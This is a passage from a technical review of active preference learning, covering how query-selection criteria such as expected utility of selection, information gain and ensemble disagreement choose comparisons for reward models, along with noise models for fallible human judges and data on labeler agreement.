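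If F is 2 for the first group and 4 for the second, their weights are ½ and ¼, so the possibility that the new run is better counts twice as much as the possibility that it is worse. These weights do not add up to 1, so the score is only a rough substitute for an expected utility. Akrour and colleagues acknowledged that it lacks the guarantees of EUS.

The robot averages this score over several runs of each candidate policy and shows the judge the best one. This can favor an erratic policy over a steady one that is better on average. Suppose the agent knows the judge's utility exactly and the best run so far is worth 5. A steady policy always yields 7, while an erratic one yields 12 or 0 with equal probability. The erratic policy averages only 6, but its EUS is ½ × 12 + ½ × 5 = 8.5, compared with 7 for the steady policy. Unlike a customer who takes the chosen laptop home, the robot may not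 be able to repeat a lucky run. In his 2024 talk, Akrour noted that comparing policies instead of runs gives only a lower bound on EUS. Here that bound is 7 for the steady policy and 6 for the erratic one, so it ranks the two policies more usefully than EUS does.

Akrour and colleagues first tested the approximation without a robot. They hid a random set of weights and had the algorithm use comparisons to search 1,000 random points for the best one. The approximation chose comparisons well, performing about as well as an estimate of EUS from 10,000 samples. Its advantage over random selection shrank as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100, which suggests that the method may help less with a large neural network.

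They then compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning on the mountain car and a 12-month version of the cancer problem. Inverse reinforcement learning, which had the advantage of starting with an expert demonstration, found an optimal policy after two rounds on the cancer problem and seven on the mountain car. APRIL caught up after about 15 comparisons on both, although each comparison gave it only one bit of information. A standard evolutionary search did not catch up on either problem during the experiment.

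Fifteen yes-or-no answers is very few for policies with 37 and 397 parameters. But the judge was again a program that never made mistakes, and on the cancer problem it preferred the treatment with the lowest sum of final tumour size and toxicity. More importantly, neither experiment included a version of APRIL that chose its demonstrations at random or used the old diversity bonus, so we don't know how many of the saved comparisons were due to EUS and how many to learning a utility from behaviour, which had already helped in the maze.

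EUS remained in use outside reinforcement learning. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) uses it to select sets of actions that a person could take to reverse an unfavourable automated decision, and cites *APRIL* among earlier applications.

### A posterior over policies

Wilson's group kept a posterior over the judge's target policy instead of estimating utilities. To measure how closely two runs resemble each other, they added up the distances between the states and actions at each step. Let d₁ be the average distance between run 1 and the runs that a candidate policy would produce from the same starting state, and d₂ the same for run 2. If the candidate is the judge's target, the probability that the judge prefers run 1 is

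Φ((d₂ − d₁) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets how often the judge errs. With σ = 1, d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 2.5, this is Φ(1.5) ≈ 0.93. If the judge does prefer run 1, the candidate's probability is multiplied by 0.93, and that of a candidate that predicted the opposite by only 0.07, before the algorithm rescales them all to add up to 1.

There are infinitely many candidate policies, so the algorithm represents the posterior with a sample of them. It draws the sample using hybrid Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to move towards more probable policies. Wilson and colleagues proposed two ways to choose a question.

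Query by disagreement picks a starting state, draws two policies from the posterior, and simulates several runs of each. If the two policies' runs differ on average by more than a threshold, the algorithm shows the judge one run from each policy. Otherwise it tries a new state and two new policies. If too many attempts fail, it uses the pair that differed most. This method is quick, and it avoids asking the judge to compare two runs that look the same.

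Expected belief change is more selective. The algorithm generates many possible questions and calculates how far each answer would shift the posterior. It measures the shift by adding up the absolute changes in every policy's probability. If two policies each have probability ½ and an answer rules one out, the shift is ½ + ½ = 1. The algorithm then asks the question with the largest average shift over the two possible answers. In our earlier example, the average shift is 0 for a and 1 for both b and c, so this measure has the same difficulty as information gain.

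This difficulty is less serious in Wilson's setting, where the distribution is over policies rather than utilities, so learning what the judge has in mind also means learning how to act. The algorithm can still waste questions on states that a good policy would never reach. To prevent this, the researchers let the designer specify which starting states are relevant, for example by leaving out those in which a bicycle has already crashed.

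The benefit of choosing questions varied greatly between the four test problems. On the mountain car, 50 questions chosen by expected belief change worked as well as more than 500 random ones. The gain was also large for balancing a pole on a cart. In both problems many different policies behave almost identically, so random questions tended to show the judge two similar runs or repeat earlier questions.

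The gain was small on the other two problems. For the acrobot, a two-link robot that has to swing up into a handstand, 25 random questions were enough to learn the target policy, which left little to improve. On the bicycle problem, the judge watched runs of 300 steps that started close to balance. Bad policies soon became obvious, and good ones were common enough to turn up in random questions. Expected belief change did slightly better than query by disagreement on every problem except the bicycle, but took about ten times as much computation.

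The tenfold saving on the mountain car probably overstates the effect of the selection rules themselves. Wilson's random method drew its policies from the prior, while the other two drew theirs from the posterior. The researchers did not test random pairs from the posterior, which would also have become more relevant as the answers came in. Their simulated judge also measured similarity exactly as the algorithm assumed, which a person is unlikely to do.

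### Volume removal and information gain

Roboticists continued this work with learned reward functions. In 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues used a criterion called volume removal to learn how people wanted a simulated car to drive. They chose each question to rule out as many of the possible weights of a linear reward function as they could, whichever answer the person gave. If the person never errs, the best question splits the remaining possibilities in half, so ten such questions would reduce 1,000 equally likely possibilities to about one.

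With a fallible judge, however, an answer makes some weights less likely without eliminating them. Volume removal then scores a question by

minᵣ E[1 − P(r | w)],

the smaller of the average reductions that the two answers would cause. Now suppose the robot shows two identical runs. The judge has to guess, so each answer has probability ½ under any weights, and the score is ½. This is the highest score possible, because the averages for the two answers always add up to 1. So one of the best questions according to this formula is a completely useless one.

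Erdem Bıyık, Sadigh and others later pointed out this problem and used information gain instead:

I = H(r) − E[H(r | w)].

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain given the person's true weights. For two identical runs, both terms are 1, so the gain is 0. A question scores highly only if the robot can't predict the answer but the person would find it easy. This helps because hard questions take longer to answer and produce more mistakes.

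### Knowing the judge or finding good behaviour

Volume removal and information gain are used to learn the judge's utility function, while EUS is used to find something the judge likes. Viappiani and Boutilier rejected the first aim for recommender systems, because reducing uncertainty has no value there unless it leads to a better recommendation. Akrour's objection to choosing questions by disagreement follows the same reasoning. For example, if a robot already avoids walls, finding out whether its owner minds dents more than scratches won't improve its behavior.

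Boutilier also argued that an agent can ignore part of the utility function because some outcomes can't occur in its current situation. But those outcomes may become possible later. If the robot moves to a house with narrower corridors, for example, it may have to choose between a dent and a scratch. An agent that expects new tasks therefore has a reason to learn more about its owner than the present task requires, but EUS doesn't include the value of this extra knowledge unless somebody adds the future tasks to the calculation.

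We can't tell from the early experiments how much the difference matters in practice. Akrour's and Wilson's groups both published in 2012, and neither tried the other's criterion on its own problems. Viappiani and Boutilier expected that criteria based on the final decision would often produce better questions than criteria that only reduce uncertainty, but the experiments in their 2020 paper compared their algorithms with one another, with random questions and with sets of individually good options.

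EUS is also harder to use in reinforcement learning than in a shop, because an agent has no catalogue of behaviours to choose from and must first find one worth asking about.

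## Choosing comparisons for neural reward models

With a neural reward model, choosing a good comparison can cost far more than getting it answered. To calculate a comparison's expected value exactly, an agent would have to retrain the reward model for each possible answer and then train a new policy on each retrained model. With 100 candidate pairs and two possible answers, that means training 200 policies to choose one comparison. At the $25 that Christiano's team paid for one Atari run, the choice would cost $5,000, compared with less than a cent for a contractor's answer.

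Expected utility of selection (EUS), the average worth of whichever option the judge picks, can be computed without retraining for each answer. But it requires a posterior over reward functions, and ordinary training produces only one set of weights. Akrour acknowledged that EUS can also require a new policy search before every question.

### Cheaper questions for robots

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, cited the work of Akrour and Viappiani on the value of information, called the exact calculation intractable and used cheaper substitutes. Their method trains simulated robots as follows:

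1. Before anyone gives feedback, the robot explores for 10,000 steps. It earns an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited.
2. The system stores all this experience in a replay buffer, draws many pairs of short clips from it and scores each pair using three reward models. The judge compares the pairs with the highest scores.
3. The reward models train on the answers, and the system recalculates the reward for every step in the buffer. The robot can then keep learning from old experience without following outdated rewards.
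4. The robot improves its policy, adds new experience to the buffer and returns to step 2.

The exploration partly addresses Akrour's complaint that, in deep methods, the judge compares only whatever behavior the agent happens to produce. Like the Paris group's choice of varied first demonstrations, it means the judge doesn't have to compare the aimless movements of an untrained robot.

Lee and colleagues tried two scores for step 2, disagreement and entropy. Disagreement is the variance between the reward models' predictions, while entropy is highest when their average prediction is 50%. Suppose two reward models give the first clip a 10% and a 90% chance of winning. Their average is 50%, so the entropy is at its maximum of 1 bit, and the variance is 0.16. If both models predict 50%, the entropy is still 1 bit but the variance is 0. In the first case, the judge's answer would help settle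 which prediction is better. In the second, both models predict that the judge has no clear preference, so the answer will probably be noise.

Both scores worked better than random selection on a four-legged walking task with 1,400 simulated comparisons, but neither did on two simpler tasks. The rest of the method seems to have helped more consistently. Recalculating old rewards and exploring first both helped the four-legged robot, and exploration also improved Christiano's method on two of three tasks. With human feedback, Lee and colleagues taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip from 50 comparisons, whereas Christiano's team had used 900. Fifty is close to the number the early groups used, although we don't know how much of the reduction came from how the comparisons were chosen.

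Choosing questions by how much the reward models disagree can also produce useless questions, as Akrour objected. If a robot has learned to walk but its buffer is full of early falls, the models may disagree most about which way of falling is worse. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that questions can improve a reward model overall but do little for the policy. They propose asking about the current policy's behaviour and changing how the agent replays its experience, so that policy learning and feedback concentrate on the same behaviour. They report needing substantially less human feedback and robot time.

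Restricting questions to current behaviour is crude, though. It excludes behaviour that the agent would never choose, but it also excludes good behaviour that the agent hasn't discovered yet, which a search for high EUS could in principle find.

### A catalogue of answers

Language models make it easier to generate candidates for comparison. A robot has no ready-made list of behaviours, but a language model can quickly write 16 answers to a prompt, which form 120 pairs. Given a posterior, calculating the expected utility of selection (EUS) for all 120 would take little computation. The main obstacle is getting a posterior that reflects the reward model's uncertainty.

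In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used an ensemble to choose comparisons. They copied a pretrained model with 417 million parameters several times, gave each copy a random final layer and trained each on a different random half of the labels. They repeatedly drew 16 of the human comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon's team had collected, and used the label of the one on which the copies disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, the reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

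To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human answers with those of a model trained on the full dataset, so they knew the correct probability for every comparison. The rank correlation between the copies' disagreement and their actual error was at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspected that copies of one pretrained model stay too similar, so they make the same mistakes without disagreeing. They also warned that a fixed pool may hide the benefits of selection, because newly written pairs could be more informative than any in the pool.

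Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, found another cause in the same data. Developers collect labels in batches, but information gain measures the value of one question at a time. If ten copies of a question each promise one bit, all ten together still provide only one. When the researchers selected comparisons by information gain alone, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. Their own method, BAL-PM, gives each comparison the score

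U(x, y₁, y₂) + β [ln D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / d].

U is the information gain from comparing answers y₁ and y₂ to prompt x. The term in brackets is a bonus for unusual prompts. D(x) measures how far x is from its nearest neighbours in the language model's internal representation, and n(x) counts the nearby prompts already selected. The function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm, and d is the number of dimensions. Selecting a prompt raises n for its neighbours, so their bonus falls before the program makes its next choice.

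BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict human preferences on the Reddit summaries, and 68% fewer on news summaries, which it had not trained on. The saving on Reddit was nearly the same with base models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters. This is the best evidence here that selection can save human labels, because people provided the labels. But the pool contained about 93,000 comparisons and only about 14,000 different prompts, so random selection wasted labels on repeated prompts, which a developer could avoid by using each prompt once. A saving of a third is also modest. Stiennon's team had estimated that doubling the comparisons raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, so 1.5 times as many would add about 0.6 points. Melo and colleagues did not test whether the better reward models led to better summaries.

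### Asking while the model improves

Vikranth Dwaracherla, Benjamin Van Roy and others at Google DeepMind have reported the largest savings. In 2024 they found that choosing answers by uncertainty improved the reward model considerably, but they kept the language model fixed. In their latest work, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated both as the answers arrived:

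1. A Gemma model with 9 billion parameters writes 16 answers to a prompt.
2. An ensemble of 100 reward models predicts the judge's choice for every pair.
3. The system asks about the pair for which these predictions vary most.
4. After 64 questions, the system updates the reward model and the language model, so the next answers come from an improved policy.

The 100 reward models share one large network and differ only in the small networks attached to it. Each small network combines a part with fixed random weights and a trainable part. The trainable part learns to compensate for the random part on familiar answers, but not necessarily on unfamiliar ones, so the models can keep disagreeing where they lack data. This design addresses the similarity that Gleave and Irving suspected, and increases the parameter count by less than 5%.

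One prompt asked whether a passage expressed a positive or negative sentiment. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Much of the benefit of choosing high-variance pairs may come from not asking people to compare two versions of the same answer.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched standard RLHF with 200,000. But the standard version compared only responses from the original language model. A fairer baseline is the same online method with random pairs from the 16 responses. That also did much better than standard RLHF, and choosing pairs by disagreement improved it further. Asghari and colleagues give a ratio only for the whole method, so we can't tell how much of the tenfold reduction came from the choice of pairs. Their projected thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons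 is much weaker evidence, because it extrapolates from fitted curves. The judge was also simulated, using a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and its choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula that the learner assumed.

Other methods approximate a posterior with less computation. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) train one reward model and treat only the roughly 512 weights in its last layer as uncertain, ignoring any uncertainty in the rest of the network. They use a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the trained weights. The curve is narrow in directions where a small change would make the model fit the answers much worse.

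To choose a question, the program draws weights from this distribution and picks the answer that scores highest under them. It then picks a rival, using a score that combines how good the rival looks with how uncertain the comparison's result is. This is closer to EUS than pure disagreement is, because it favors pairs in which both answers might be good. On a standard two-dimensional optimisation problem, weighting the two parts of the score equally required the fewest comparisons. In ten dimensions, a method based on Gaussian processes ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the neural method completed all 4,000. Wirth and colleagues had reason to doubt that Gaussian processes would scale, but that didn't rule out other Bayesian methods. Cercola and colleagues also report gains on a language model, although it had only 70 million parameters.

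### When random comparisons do as well

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) used active selection with DPO. Its rule looks almost like the opposite of choosing pairs by disagreement. It selects the pairs for which DPO's implied rewards differ most, which are those where the model is most confident about which answer the judge will prefer. If the model is right, the judge's choice teaches it little, but if it is wrong, DPO makes a large correction. One version first narrows the prompts to those for which the model's answers are least predictable.

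In each round, the program selected 128 pairs, GPT-4 judged them, and the researchers retrained the original model on all the judgments so far. On film reviews, a model trained on 256 selected pairs beat the original model 82% of the time, compared with 76% for random pairs. The advantage fell to 3 points at 512 pairs and 2 at 768. On Reddit summaries, the advantage rose from 1 point at 256 pairs to 4 at 512. The results are averages of nine runs, but the models had only about 800 million parameters.

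*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rule to newer models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, updating them continuously, and found no consistent improvement over random pairs. In one set of tests, the researchers trained three models to be harmless with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Random selection gave higher win rates with all three, by 3 to 19 percentage points. They suggest that pretrained models need little steering and that the models' answers are already varied enough for random pairs to work well.

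Active selection did help prevent collapse. When Gemma-2B trained on the scores of two open reward models, random selection lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of about 10 points with one and 12 with the other. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. Each average comes from only three runs, and the results varied enormously between runs. Win rates are also hard to trust when a model collapses. One model ended up returning an empty answer to every prompt, yet the reward model still preferred its answers to the original model's more than 70% of the time.

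Active selection took about 181 seconds per round of questions and training, compared with 9 for random selection. Oh and colleagues consider this twentyfold increase hard to justify, which is fair when another model supplies the labels but less persuasive when people do. Gleave and Irving assumed that a person needs five minutes to compare two summaries, so one human answer would take longer than the extra 172 seconds of computing.

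### Why the results differ

Selection can only help if some candidates are more useful than others. In one test in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) filled more than half of an 8,000-comparison training set with pairs of nearly equal quality, saying that such a set highlights the importance of careful selection. The model trained on selected comparisons won 60% of the time against one trained on random comparisons. In a test on film reviews, they didn't fill the pool this way and got the same win rate with a quarter as many labels as random selection.

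| Study | Candidates | Judge | Largest model tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Existing pairs | People | 417 million parameters | No gain over random |
| Melo and colleagues | Existing pairs, many with the same prompt | People | 140 billion | 33–68% fewer labels than random |
| Muldrew and colleagues | New answers | GPT-4 | 805 million | Usually 1–6 points above random |
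| Das and colleagues | Existing pairs | Sentiment classifier or reward model | 2 billion | 60% wins against random |
| Asghari and colleagues | 16 new answers per prompt | Reward model | 9 billion | Better than random; tenfold saving over offline RLHF |
| Oh and colleagues | New answers | Reward models and GPT-5 models | 7 billion | No consistent gain over random |

The strength of the pretrained model doesn't explain the pattern by itself. The saving that Melo's team measured didn't shrink between 7 and 140 billion parameters, as it should have if better models made selection pointless. But Melo's team tested how well a reward model predicts people's choices, while Oh's test measured how well a language model behaves after training. A language model may behave well even if the reward model used to train it is fairly rough.

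The label budget probably matters too. Muldrew's team stopped at 768 labels, while each of Oh's training sets contained 10,000 examples. On an easy task, random selection may match active selection long before 10,000 labels. Confidence may also be a poor selection rule for larger models, and disagreement a better one. Oh's team tested only one active method, so their results do not contradict Asghari's. A useful next experiment would compare confidence, disagreement and EUS on the same newly written answers, with human judges.

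### What the guarantees assume

Das and colleagues also proved that random selection can fail. Their example has N prompts with two answers each, and two numbers describe each answer. For all but one prompt, the better answer's numbers differ from the worse one's by (1, 0). For the remaining prompt, they differ by (−½, √3/2). The judge's true weights are α(½, √3/2), so the better answer scores α/2 higher on every prompt.

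If random selection misses the odd prompt and the judge always picks the better answer, the best-fitting weights of the same length are (α, 0). These weights score the better answer to the odd prompt α/2 lower than the worse one, so the policy chooses the worse one. With 10,000 prompts and 100 questions, the proof shows that this happens at least 98% of the time.

However, the proof is about a policy's performance on its worst prompt. In this example α is about 18.4, so the policy loses 9.2 on the odd prompt but less than 0.001 on average, and an ordinary win rate wouldn't reveal the problem. The loss is harmless if the odd prompt is an obscure request for a poem, but serious if it is a rare medical emergency. The experiments above mostly measured average performance, so they may understate how much careful selection of comparisons helps with rare but important requests.

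Das and colleagues' algorithm selects the comparison whose features differ most from those it has already tested. Its worst-case error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, where T is the number of comparisons. Halving the bound takes about four times as many comparisons. The main proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features, that the features and weights are bounded, and that the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. An extension allows other kinds of reward function.

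The bound also contains √κ, where κ is large if some choices are nearly certain, because the judge's answers then reveal little about the size of the difference in reward. κ is about 150 if the largest possible difference is 5, and about 22,000 if it is 10.

In reinforcement learning, an agent can't request just any trajectory to show the judge. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: Randomized Exploration Meets Experimental Design*, point out that many methods with guarantees search for informative policies in a way that is intractable even in small problems. Their alternative draws a random reward function from those that remain plausible, trains a policy for it and compares a run of that policy with a run of the previous one. An improved version collects a batch of such pairs and selects those that test the most new combinations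 of features.

The proof assumes a linear reward, the Bradley–Terry model and a reinforcement learning algorithm that reliably finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward function, which deep reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to do. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the basic version's average loss per round is at most √(κd³/T), where d is the number of features. With 512 features, d³ is about 134 million, so the bound is far too loose to determine how many labels to collect in practice. Like the early methods, the algorithm generates new behaviour to compare, but it also has to search for a new policy whenever it updates the reward. The batch version does this less often because it collects many comparisons between updates.

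## Modelling a judge who makes mistakes

The guarantees for active selection assume a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry formula and so almost never errs when one option is much better than the other. Real judges sometimes make such errors because they lose concentration, misunderstand the task or press the wrong button. Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2013), in *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, noted that teachers make mistakes when two demonstrations are close or when they are equally bad, which is common while a robot is untrained.

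Fifteen answers may be too few for random mistakes to average out, as they may over hundreds of thousands, so the early groups had to decide how strongly an algorithm should react to an answer that contradicts the rest of its evidence. The noise model determines this by assigning a probability to each kind of mistake.

### What one wrong answer costs

Let z be the utility of the option the judge chose minus the utility of the option the judge rejected. A judge who picks an option that is worse by 5 gives an answer with z = −5. The early methods treated such answers in different ways:

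- The Paris group's ranking support vector machine has no probabilities. It gives each answer a penalty, called slack, of max(0, 1 − z).
- With Gaussian noise, which Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani used in 2005, the judge perceives each utility with a random error of standard deviation σ. The answer then has probability Φ(z / (√2 σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
- Under the Luce–Shepard rule, the judge picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(U/T), where the temperature T sets how erratic the judge is. For two options and T = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).
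- Wirth's 2016 method mixes that formula with a step function, as Wirth and colleagues describe in their survey. After n answers, the step function has weight 1 − 1/n and the logistic formula has weight 1/n. The step function is 1 if the utilities agree with the answer and 0 if they don't.

The table compares these with the assumption by Christiano's team in 2017 that 10% of answers are random, and with a 2014 model from Akrour's group, which the next part explains. The penalty is −ln P, except for the support vector machine. The last column compares the true utility function with one that ranks everything in reverse. It shows how many correct answers at a gap of 1 the judge must give, after one wrong answer at a gap of 5, before the true function fits at least as well as the reversed one.

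| Noise model | Probability of the wrong answer | Penalty | Correct answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking support vector machine | – | 6 | 3 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.0002 | 8.5 | 8 |
| Luce–Shepard, T = 1 | 0.007 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Luce–Shepard with 10% random answers | 0.056 | 2.9 | 4 |
| Wirth's mixture, weights for n = 10 | 0.0007 | 7.3 | 3 |
| Akrour's 2014 model, M = 10 | 0.077 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Akrour's 2014 model, M = 5 | 0 | Infinite | No number is enough |

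The models differ more as mistakes get larger. At a gap of 10, the Gaussian penalty rises to about 28 and the Luce–Shepard penalty to 10. The penalty with random answers stays at 3, because the judge answers at random 10% of the time and half of those answers are wrong, so no answer can have a probability below 5%. Wirth's mixture penalizes every contradiction heavily, and more so as answers accumulate, so it tends towards the utility function that contradicts the fewest answers.

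### A judge of unknown competence

Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, described the judge's competence by a threshold δ, measured in the same units as utility. If the gap between two options is larger than δ, the judge always picks the better one. Otherwise, the answer has probability

P(z | δ) = ½ + z / (2δ).

For example, a judge with δ = 2 is right 75% of the time when the gap is 1 and always right when the gap is 3. A smaller δ means a more competent judge.

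The algorithm doesn't know δ, so it assumes that every value between 0 and some maximum M is equally likely. Averaging over these values gives

P(z) = ½ + (z / 2M)(1 + ln(M / |z|))

for gaps up to M. The logarithm comes from averaging z / (2δ) over the values of δ that are larger than the gap. For larger gaps, P is 1 if the judge picked the better option and 0 if not.

Akrour and colleagues considered M easy to interpret, since it is the gap above which the judge makes no mistakes. But if M = 5 and the judge does make a mistake at a gap of 5, the algorithm permanently rules out the true utility function, because the model gives that answer probability zero. The model tolerates every possible mistake only if M is larger than the largest possible gap, but a larger M makes the algorithm learn less from each answer.

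The researchers let δ vary between answers, so that a mistake affects only the term for that answer. If δ were the same for every answer, a single mistake at a gap of 3 would mean that δ was more than 3, and a correct answer at a gap of 1 would have a probability of at most ⅔. Ten such answers would together have a probability of at most (⅔)¹⁰ ≈ 0.02, so a wrong utility function that happens to explain the mistake might fit better. The researchers expected learning to be slower with a varying δ, but thought it was more suitable when users change their minds, come to understand the task differently or take turns.

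With a separate δ for each answer, the posterior is a simple product. The probability of a set of utility weights w is proportional to

P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(zₜ),

where each gap depends on w. This closed form saves the algorithm from having to estimate δ, although it still has to sample many possible values of w. It also means that the algorithm never learns how competent a particular judge is. It starts each new answer with the same uniform distribution over δ, even if the judge has just given twenty consistent answers.

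### What noise does to the choice of question

The expected utility of selection (EUS) is lower with a fallible judge, who sometimes picks the worse option. The average loss on a comparison is the gap between the two options multiplied by the probability of a mistake. This loss is small when the gap is small, because a mistake makes little difference, and when the gap is large, because the judge rarely makes one. It is largest at a gap of about 0.28M, where the judge errs about 18% of the time and the average loss is 0.28M × 0.18 ≈ 0.05M, or more exactly M/19.64.

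The algorithm can therefore choose its questions as if the judge were perfect, which is much easier to compute. If it can choose both options, its question is worth at most M/19.64 less than the best possible one, or about 0.25 less when M = 5. The noise model still matters when the algorithm interprets the answer.

### The 2014 experiments

Akrour and colleagues first tested the method on a grid of 25 squares, with a simulated judge who made mistakes in the way the algorithm assumed. They varied the judge's actual competence and the competence the algorithm assumed, which was never higher than the actual level. Actual competence mattered most, but underestimating it also did harm. The algorithm then learned more slowly and kept showing poor behaviour, and because poor demonstrations are hard to tell apart, the same judge made more mistakes. When the algorithm assumed that a competent judge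 was competent, it soon showed better behaviour, which made the judge's task easier.

This feedback loop may be the paper's most useful result, because it means a judge's error rate also depends on what the agent chooses to show. A judge who seems careless early in training may become reliable once the options are worth comparing.

The number of answers needed was small:

| Task | Answers needed |
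|---|---|
| Grid with 25 squares | 30 |
| Nao humanoid robot, 13 states | 10 |
| Nao humanoid robot, 20 states | 24 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 |
| Riding a bicycle | 15 |

For comparison, Wilson's method needed about 15 answers for the pole and 20 for the bicycle. This is weak evidence about the noise model, because the two methods also differ in what they learn and in how long the judge watches. None of the experiments included a version of the new method that assumed a perfect judge.

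### A mistake on a real robot

*APRIL* assumed that the judge never errs. In 2013 the Paris group (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag) reported in *On-board Robot Interactive Training* that this assumption hardly held with a real judge once they moved from simulations to a physical robot. They used an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a low-resolution camera, which had to drive up to another robot whose lights were on. The e-puck reduced each camera image to one of 16 states, 15 for the position of the lights and one for "nothing in sight". After each demonstration, the judge touched the front sensors if the demonstration was better than the previous best and the back sensors if it was worse.

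After five answers, all five runs had produced a policy that reached the target, but then the average performance dropped. According to the logs, the judge in one run had preferred a demonstration that spent much less time at the target. This mistake, in the third answer, made "nothing in sight" the state with the highest estimated utility, so the robot learned to look away from its target. It recovered after one more answer.

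*Interactive Robot Education*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, appears to describe the same five runs, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The judges were the researchers themselves, who knew the task well. One mistake in five short runs is too little to estimate an error rate or to show that the noise model caused the recovery. Akrour and colleagues also set M to ½, although the utility gap could in principle reach √2. Under that setting, a sufficiently bad mistake would have had probability zero.

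*On-board Robot Interactive Training* also let the judge touch the side sensors to say that a demonstration was neither better nor worse. The algorithm recorded this tie as two answers, one preferring each demonstration. Their joint probability, P(z) × P(−z), is highest when the gap is zero, so a tie favours utility functions that rate the two demonstrations equally. Christiano's team later treated ties in almost the same way.

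### The random answers that dropped out of the loss

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. They reasoned, sensibly, that people have a constant chance of making an error, however large the difference in reward between the two options. They said this and their other changes to the basic method had helped in early experiments, but they didn't test this change separately in their ablations, so we can't tell how much it helped.

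Their results give some idea of how much less useful real judges are than error-free ones. On all but one of the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated error-free ones to equally useful. On the remaining task, they were more useful. On most Atari games, training with human answers often worked about as well as training with 40% fewer simulated ones. Mistakes may explain only part of the difference, since the contractors also disagreed with one another and worked at uneven rates.

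The usual loss for language models leaves out the random answers. For each comparison, it is just

L(z) = ln(1 + e^(−z)),

where z is the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. In DPO, z is the difference between the two implied rewards. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry reward model and DPO as the two mainstream approaches and adds a model of noisy labels separately. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), standard DPO treats all labels as ground truth. That is slightly too strong, because the formula does expect mistakes on close comparisons. It just doesn't expect them on easy ones.

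The slope of the loss shows how strongly a label affects the model. At z = −5, the plain loss has a slope of 0.99, almost the maximum of 1. Allowing for 10% random answers reduces the slope to 0.11, and at z = −10 to less than 0.001. A label that contradicts everything else the model has learned therefore still has a strong effect on training under the plain loss, but little effect under the 2017 version.

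With enough labels, the plain loss can still tolerate many random mistakes. Suppose one answer is clearly better, but 10% of the labels are wrong. The best-fitting gap is then ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2, however large the true gap is. The model underestimates how much better the answer is but still ranks the two correctly. The order reverses only when more than half of the labels are wrong.

### How often judges disagree

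In 2022, the contractors who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Recent figures are not much higher. *TaP* (2025) reports that people agreed nearly 80% of the time on a sample of 300 prompts. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), PhD students compared answers using written criteria and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team also removed 15% of the samples because the annotators could not agree on them.

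Agreement rates make judges look worse than they are, because it takes only one mistake to produce a disagreement. If two judges each err with probability e, independently of each other, they agree with probability

(1 − e)² + e².

Agreement of 73% therefore corresponds to an error rate of about 16%, and agreement of 80% to about 11%. This calculation assumes that every comparison has a correct answer, but two people may also disagree because they want different things. A later section discusses such disagreements.

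That explanation works less well when people disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time, which would correspond to an error rate of 20%. When they had originally called an answer "slightly better", they preferred it again only 59% of the time. These numbers come from only 75 comparisons, 29 of them slight preferences, but they fit the idea that people err most when the options are close.

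Better tools can improve the labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers had a set of carefully verified comparisons relabeled in several ways. People working without AI tools matched the verified labels 81% of the time on one measure and 76% on another. When people had help from language models and could consult similar examples, these rates rose to 93% and 84%.

AI judges agree with each other more often than people do, and in *TaP* they agreed over 90% of the time. But models that share a bias will also agree, so agreement isn't evidence of accuracy. In the robot tasks of *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), where the right answer was known, a model that judged images gave the wrong preference roughly 20 to 30% of the time.

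Software can also search a finished dataset for suspicious labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for five public datasets. The share of flagged labels ranged from 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF to 48% in SHP, with 39% in HH-RLHF. The higher figures can hardly be error rates, because labels wrong 48% of the time would be almost worthless. Nobody checked the flagged labels, which probably include many that are correct but hard to predict.

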